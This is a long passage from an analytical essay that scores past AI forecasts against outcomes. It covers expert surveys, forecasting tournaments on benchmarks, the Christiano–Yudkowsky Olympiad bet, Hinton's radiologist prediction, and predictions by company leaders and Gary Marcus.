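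On 8 September 2026, 21 months after that survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the day after its release.

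People had a part in both results. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach to Navier–Stokes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's description of the task doesn't mention working alone, and a forecast of 2054 can't have depended on whether AI had human help, though a strict judge could say that AI solved neither problem entirely alone. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI, said in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* that "AI has solved a Millennium [Prize] Problem".

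The forecast was off by slightly more under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it in less than a year. A lab did this one in September 2026, so it was arguably feasible by late 2025, within a year of the survey.

A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers thought 2026 was impossible. If the chance of success is the same every year and reaches 50% after 29 years, the chance of success within the first 21 months is

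$$1 - 0.5^{\,1.75/29} \approx 4\%$$

Bad luck is a poor explanation, even though events with a 4% chance do happen, because the researchers' forecasts for the Putnam contest and publishable theorems were also decades too late. All three errors probably have the same cause, which is that the researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

The error was easier to make in 2024 than it now looks. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models had trouble with arithmetic in 2023 and came close to the best high-school contestants only in 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between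 solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Some other forecasters came closer. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035, and about a quarter of their probability fell before 2030. Their question was stricter than the survey's, because it required an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Their date was still nine years too late, and 17 is a small group, but the researchers' was 28 years too late. (Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few public figures to foresee the progress in mathematics.)

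The survey's mathematics forecast also fits badly with its other answers. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for machines beating people at every task moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042, while the date for solving a famous mathematical problem moved later, from 2050 to about 2054. It would be odd to expect machines to be better than every mathematician for 12 years before solving such a problem, though this is possible in principle, since no mathematician has solved it either. The two sets of answers probably came mostly from different people, because each respondent sees only a few of the tasks. In 2023, about 250 of the 2,778 respondents answered about any one task. If AI Impacts divided up the questions in the same way in 2024, around 140 people answered the mathematics question.

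### Experts in AI or in forecasting?

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone who trains image classifiers may have no practice in stating probabilities and no special knowledge of robotics or mathematics. Respondents also answer quickly, since the whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour and predicting dates is only part of it.

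The researchers disagree too much for most of them to be right. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of their estimates ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048. They may also be biased about their own profession. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named a job in computing or mathematics.

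Grace accepts much of this. In the AI Impacts reply to critics, she calls the predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She adds that when experts disagree widely, most of them must be wrong, but the group can still be right because individual errors can cancel out. That is true, and it may be why the 2016 survey got the total number of milestones nearly right. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the group shares, as the mathematics forecasts show.

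Her main defence is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate AI now or later is guessing how fast AI will improve, even if no official writes down a date. She argues that guesses from many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to trust any particular year they predict.

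AI Impacts has also made the surveys easier to check than most expert opinion. It keeps the questions almost unchanged, publishes their wording and reports how much the answers depend on it. Without that work, Levermore could not have scored the 2016 milestones, and the contradiction between tasks and occupations might have gone unnoticed. The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey will provide a better test than Levermore's, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave all but four of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

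Lack of forecasting practice is probably not the main reason for the recent errors. Todd found that superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026 by more than AI experts did.

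## How accurate are forecasting tournaments on AI test scores?

Superforecasters are people who have done well in contests where organisers score participants' probabilities for future events, mostly in world politics. Since 2021, several organisers have run similar contests about AI. Benchmark scores suit these contests because they are precise and change quickly, so forecasts can be checked without waiting decades. Tournament forecasters also tend to work harder than survey respondents. In one tournament they typically spent dozens of hours, while AI Impacts' questionnaire took about 15 minutes.

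### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. It covered four benchmarks, including two that became well known. These were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score by any AI system as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Prizes totalled $5,000 for each benchmark, or about $20 per person for each prediction.

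| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. On MATH, AI systems had already almost reached the 52% that the forecasters expected for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even 52% was surprisingly high, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%.

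The miss on MATH was partly an accident of timing. Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But that would only have postponed the miss by a year, because the forecast for June 2023 was 21% and the result was 69.6%.

Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, so some seemed more certain than they were. This doesn't explain much either. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. It gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026.

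In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with several others. He and the Metaculus crowd did best. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH, where the result was now within their range, but they missed badly again on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already said publicly that combining the methods of two existing models would give about 74.2%.

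Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of ways to improve the models, with a rough estimate of the gain from each. Looking back, he attributed 4 points of the actual gain to a better balance between model size and training data, 5 to a bigger model, 2 to more data and 8 to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted 1 point because the new model had less specialised mathematical training, for a total of 18. He had listed most of these sources in advance but had forgotten that new models would train on more data.

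Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus above the AI experts from another tournament, held in 2022, with that tournament's superforecasters next and Hypermind last. He was one of the contestants, and his ranking covers only two benchmarks. The 2022 tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected by then. On MATH, the experts' median for 2024 was 80% and his own was 80.7%. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the start of 2025, so even the forecasters who did well in 2023 were probably too cautious about 2024.

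### Metaculus's longer record

Metaculus staff analysed all 152 AI questions the site had resolved by early 2023. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, which is 17% better than always saying 50%. A forecast that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182, or 27% better than that baseline. An earlier critic calculated a crowd score of 0.237, close to chance, but used only some of the questions. The staff also calculated that if the crowd's probabilities had all been exactly right, it would still have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with good calibration, though Metaculus has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

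In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Across all of them, the crowd was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over every possible answer, which is a low standard for a contest with prize money.

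Prieto doubts that some of these questions measured AI progress. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasters' underestimates of benchmark results are therefore more relevant than the lack of bias across all the questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts,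 and everyone could revise their forecasts after another round of debate. The incentives rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

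| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. One reason is that the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the result was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which made them more accurate in the case of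 AI.

Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark results fit neither description, so forecasting well on the full set of questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting AI.

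### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the six-problem International Math Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the company as saying that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students do, with no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

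Two well-known writers on AI risk had also forecast this event. In an exchange in November 2021, Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out how much credit the winner should get. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain

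$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

which means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it did not, Christiano would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

or about 10% more trust. The rule gives more credit to Yudkowsky because both of them thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would say little about who understood AI better. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so people could reasonably adjust their trust by less.

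| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Anyone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Yudkowsky did better than the others on this question, but all of them did badly. Some people were less doubtful at the time. When a market on the question opened on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, one trader reported pushing the probability down from 58% to 40%. A former medallist replied to Christiano that existing algebra software could probably solve most Olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into equations, so a gold medal might require solving only a couple more problems. This argument was more specific than "this looks very hard" and turned out to be a better guide.

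Readers disagreed about whether OpenAI's announcement met the exact terms of the bet. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025, and he was narrowly right. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the gold-level systems of 2025 all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest, and that several systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

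AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure | Shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
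| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

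These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in 2022. Two of the five were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges did. The OSWorld comparison is the least reliable of the five because the benchmark's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

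The worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where respondents expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI found that many of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on such a test, for fear of attracting attention from regulators and the public. They were predicting what companies would publish as well as what the models could do, and companies were more willing to publish high scores than they expected.

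The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because AI Digest had shown respondents an old figure for OpenAI. With up-to-date numbers, the starting point would have been about $6.4 billion, and someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion. That is still far below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. OpenAI raised the three ratings that it kept in use. Respondents had put the chance of an increase at 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and similar weapons. The Brier score for the three forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where respondents doubted that a model could give much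 help to people with only basic training.

### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks the same people for forecasts. The panel has over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts.

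Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, used his own answers as a comparison in October 2026. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he had predicted 23% by the same date, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

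The panel's experts were also too cautious about mathematical research. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI had done so by November 2026, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect that the event happened 14 years before the deadline.

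The panel had much more recent information when it forecast METR's time horizon in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise in those three weeks was more than 80% of the increase that experts expected by December.

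Todd did better here, with a forecast of 6 hours. He is assessing his own forecasts, so he is not neutral, but he is open about the misses. He says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one.

The panel also underestimated some measures of AI use. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

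### Why the AI Digest survey looks better

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted results only about a year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament predicted results two or three years ahead. The tournament forecasters stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

The timing of the AI Digest survey was also lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The almost perfect overall forecast of 40% therefore combines two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before the announcement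 and 275 who answered after it, so about two-thirds had seen the o3 news.

The respondents were also unusual. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. The comparison with LEAP on FrontierMath suggests that this affected their forecasts. AI Digest's median respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, answering more than six months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The two groups may have started from different figures, since OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% and Epoch AI's own tests gave at most 18.7%, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap between their forecasts.

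Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. Following AI closely probably mattered more than having a particular view of where it would lead. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore little evidence that the respondents' date of 2030 for human-level AI is right, although AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading would suggest it.

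The choice of questions also helped. A benchmark score of 72% can rise by only 28 points, which limits how far too low a forecast can be. Revenue has no such ceiling, and the same respondents' revenue forecasts were off by almost a factor of two. The questions also covered 2025, when the FrontierMath record rose by about 17 points, rather than 2026, when it rose by more than 50 in nine months.

### Why were the superforecasters too low?

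Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) and then adjust it for the details. This works well when the world changes slowly. It probably worked poorly for AI in 2022, because most of the history they could draw on came from a period of slower progress. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had not noticed Minerva, and their forecasts rose a lot once they had.

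Base rates could still have allowed for a jump if forecasters had chosen better past cases. One reader of Steinhardt's first results pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. MATH went from 6.9% to 50.3% in about the same time. Forecasters who looked at what usually happens to new benchmarks, and not just at the slow early progress on MATH, would have had good reason to expect a wide range of outcomes.

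In 2022, superforecasters' predictions were lower than the experts' partly because they knew less about AI. The experts knew about Minerva in time, and one participant in the tournament sat out the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's score months before the public did. But this difference in knowledge can't explain why the experts' forecasts were also too low. By 2026 the gap had closed or even reversed. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes, but they were still too cautious about the next few months.

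It is also possible to read too much into four questions. If the four results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the chance of all four happening would be

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

by the superforecasters' numbers and about 0.002 by the experts', a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the results were not independent. Better language models raised all four, and two of the four were about mathematics. Suppose that everything depended on whether language models improved quickly, so that the Olympiad gold could happen only if the other three results did too. The chance of all four is then just the chance of the gold, 2.3% against 8.6%, and the ratio is less than 4 to 1. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower figure.

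In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a general weakness of the field. Later results have eased this shortage a little. Forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022, on MMLU again in 2023, and on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025 and 2026. It would be hard to attribute all of these errors to one unexpected model, although much of the error may come from the same failure to believe that fast progress would continue.

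### Do groups beat individuals?

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it also beat assuming no change, but it did not beat assuming the trend would continue.

A simple model shows how quickly the benefit of averaging runs out. Suppose every forecast has the same bias $b$, plus an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average of $N$ forecasts is

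$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If forecasters are on average 10 points too low, and individual forecasts typically vary by 20 points around that average, one forecaster will typically be off by about 22 points ($\sqrt{100 + 400}$). The average of 25 forecasters will be off by about 11 points, and the average of 100 by about 10. Nearly all the benefit of averaging comes from the first couple of dozen forecasters, and adding more doesn't remove the shared 10-point error.

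This fits what Prieto found on Metaculus, where questions attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters and forecasts were no more accurate on questions that attracted more. It also fits the Olympiad forecasts, where dozens of superforecasters gave estimates that were collectively too low. The debates in the tournament could have reduced the shared bias, and may have done so on MATH, since one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. But the final forecasts were still far too low after months of argument.

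Another way to improve a group forecast is to give more weight to people with good records. At Metaculus, this helped on yes-or-no questions about AI, but on quantities such as benchmark scores, the weighted forecast did slightly worse than the unweighted one (0.103 compared with 0.096, where lower is better). The weighted forecast also pushes the crowd's probabilities further towards certainty, and the crowd was already overconfident on the quantities it got most wrong.

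## How have public predictions by company leaders and critics fared?

Company leaders and critics choose what to predict, how to word it and whether to mention it again, whereas tournament forecasters can't skip awkward questions because the organisers choose them. Few leaders or critics state a probability, so anyone checking their predictions can usually only judge them as right, wrong or late.

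### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked at Google, made the best-known of these predictions on 27 October 2016, at a conference held by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab at a business school in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

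The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was about a task and within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which was neither. The advice makes sense only if hospitals would need far fewer radiologists once machines could read scans.

The prediction about the task looked right almost immediately. CheXNet, a 2017 program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026).

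But most of these products answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers did not use, and one radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Hinton's prediction came true within a year for some findings, but by 2021 it had not come true for radiologists' reading as a whole. Mousa's evidence suggests that it still had not by late 2025.

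The record of mammogram software was already a warning in 2016. American clinics had used software to help read mammograms since 1998, after it did well in trials. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts spotted barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts spotted 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one was clear.

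*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa gives a lower figure for that year, $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015. Inflation accounts for most of that rise, but pay in a declining profession doesn't normally outpace inflation. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings.

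### Why the job outlasted the task

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If $s$ is the share of time spent reading, and software takes over all of it, each radiologist can handle

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many scans, assuming the other work grows in proportion. With $s = 0.36$ that is about 1.56, so every radiologist would still have a job if demand for scans rose by 56%. This is not far-fetched. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and results came back faster, scans per insured American rose by 60%.

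The answer depends heavily on $s$, the share of the day spent reading scans. A radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of the day reading scans could handle ten times as many if software did the reading, and demand is unlikely to grow tenfold. Hinton seems to have had such a radiologist in mind. In the Big Technology podcast interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says his model for a radiologist was a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans.

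These popular arguments mostly explain why radiologists might keep their jobs even if software read scans by itself, and hospitals hardly use such software yet. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Limited software and the rules better explain why radiologists have kept their jobs so far. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Caseloads did grow by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but an ageing population would have pushed them up anyway.

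Hinton has corrected himself more than once. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His explanation fits his sentence about deep learning but not his coyote remark, which was plainly about people's jobs. In the 2026 interview he went further, calling it "a bad prediction" and himself "way early", though he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thinks he underestimated the time by a factor of about three, which would change his five years to fifteen and move the date to about 2031.

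The advice, if followed, would have done more harm than the prediction. A five-year halt in radiology training would have left the country about 6,000 radiologists short, on top of existing vacancies, based on the 2025 intake of 1,208 trainees a year.

### Amodei on code

The forecasts that company leaders made about 2025 and 2026 had much shorter deadlines. The table also includes two by the critic Gary Marcus.

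| Who and when | Forecast | Capability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Met on some teams | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Met in programming | Depends on what counts as joining |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any one person in 2025 | Missed | No claim |
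| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians likely within a year | Met, or about two months late | No claim |
| Marcus, replying to Schmidt | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong | No claim |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025 | Correct | No claim |

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, and he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure.

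If he meant everybody's code, he was clearly wrong. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Google's own figure was 75% of new code in April 2026.

A more charitable reading is that Amodei was predicting only how much of Anthropic's own code AI would write. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the prediction and based partly on conversations with employees, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects. A few teams had reached 90%. By then, Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams". Redwood Research expected the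 prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after he made it.

Amodei's forecast was a good one. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that in May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei spoke, Anthropic's finance chief put the share at "90%-plus". Dagens' *AI is now writing 80% of Anthropic's code* gives the company's figure for merged code that month as just over 80%, up from single digits a year before. The share rose very fast, but even at his own company Amodei's forecast was at least eight months late.

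The share of code written by AI may overstate how much AI adds to engineers' output. METR (2026) notes that AI may produce large amounts of low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines worth a tenth as much each. AI then writes 90% of the code, but the value of the engineer's output rises by only 90%, not tenfold. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study from October 2026 in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review code any faster.

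### Altman, Musk and Schmidt

Altman wrote in a blog post that in 2025 the first AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote only "may", the forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades the loudest forecasts it can find, marks it as missed. That grade seems harsh on the claim about joining the workforce. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months by late January 2026, so agents were doing a real job somewhere by the end of 2025. There is little sign that they materially changed the output of companies in general.

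In April 2025, Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, predicted that AI employees with their own memories, roles and company logins would arrive within a year. On the anniversary, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) called this "dead wrong". The prediction was probably wrong about ordinary companies, though the article's evidence is security failures and publicity stunts rather than a count of companies that had tried AI employees.

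Musk's forecast for 2025 has no agreed test, but one person who is better than AI at something intellectual is enough to refute it. In July 2025, a few teenagers solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the best AI systems failed to solve. A month earlier, Musk had also said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". Taken literally, "for sure" means a probability of 100%, so the forecast will get the worst possible Brier score if superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026.

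Schmidt did much better. He thought it "likely" that world-class mathematicians "that are AI based" would emerge within a year, by July 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture in May, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. Most experts' forecasts were off by decades, so it is only a minor objection to Schmidt's that people still picked the questions.

### The critics, by the same rules

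Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Neither man gave a number. If "likely" means 70% and "pure fantasy" means 5%, the scoring rule that Christiano proposed for his Olympiad bet gives Schmidt

$$\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.05} \approx 3.8 \text{ bits}$$

so someone who had trusted the two equally on this subject should now trust Schmidt about fourteen times as much. The exact number depends on guesses about what they meant, but any reasonable guess makes this a bad miss for Marcus.

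Marcus's prediction for 2025 came true. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up ten tasks for a bet about the end of 2027, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, marks him correct and credits AI with perhaps one task, a test of reading comprehension. Marcus deserves credit, though the prediction was fairly safe because it allowed for four successes in under a year. The bet is still open, as is his forecast that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". That forecast will be hard to judge because nobody has defined "very little".

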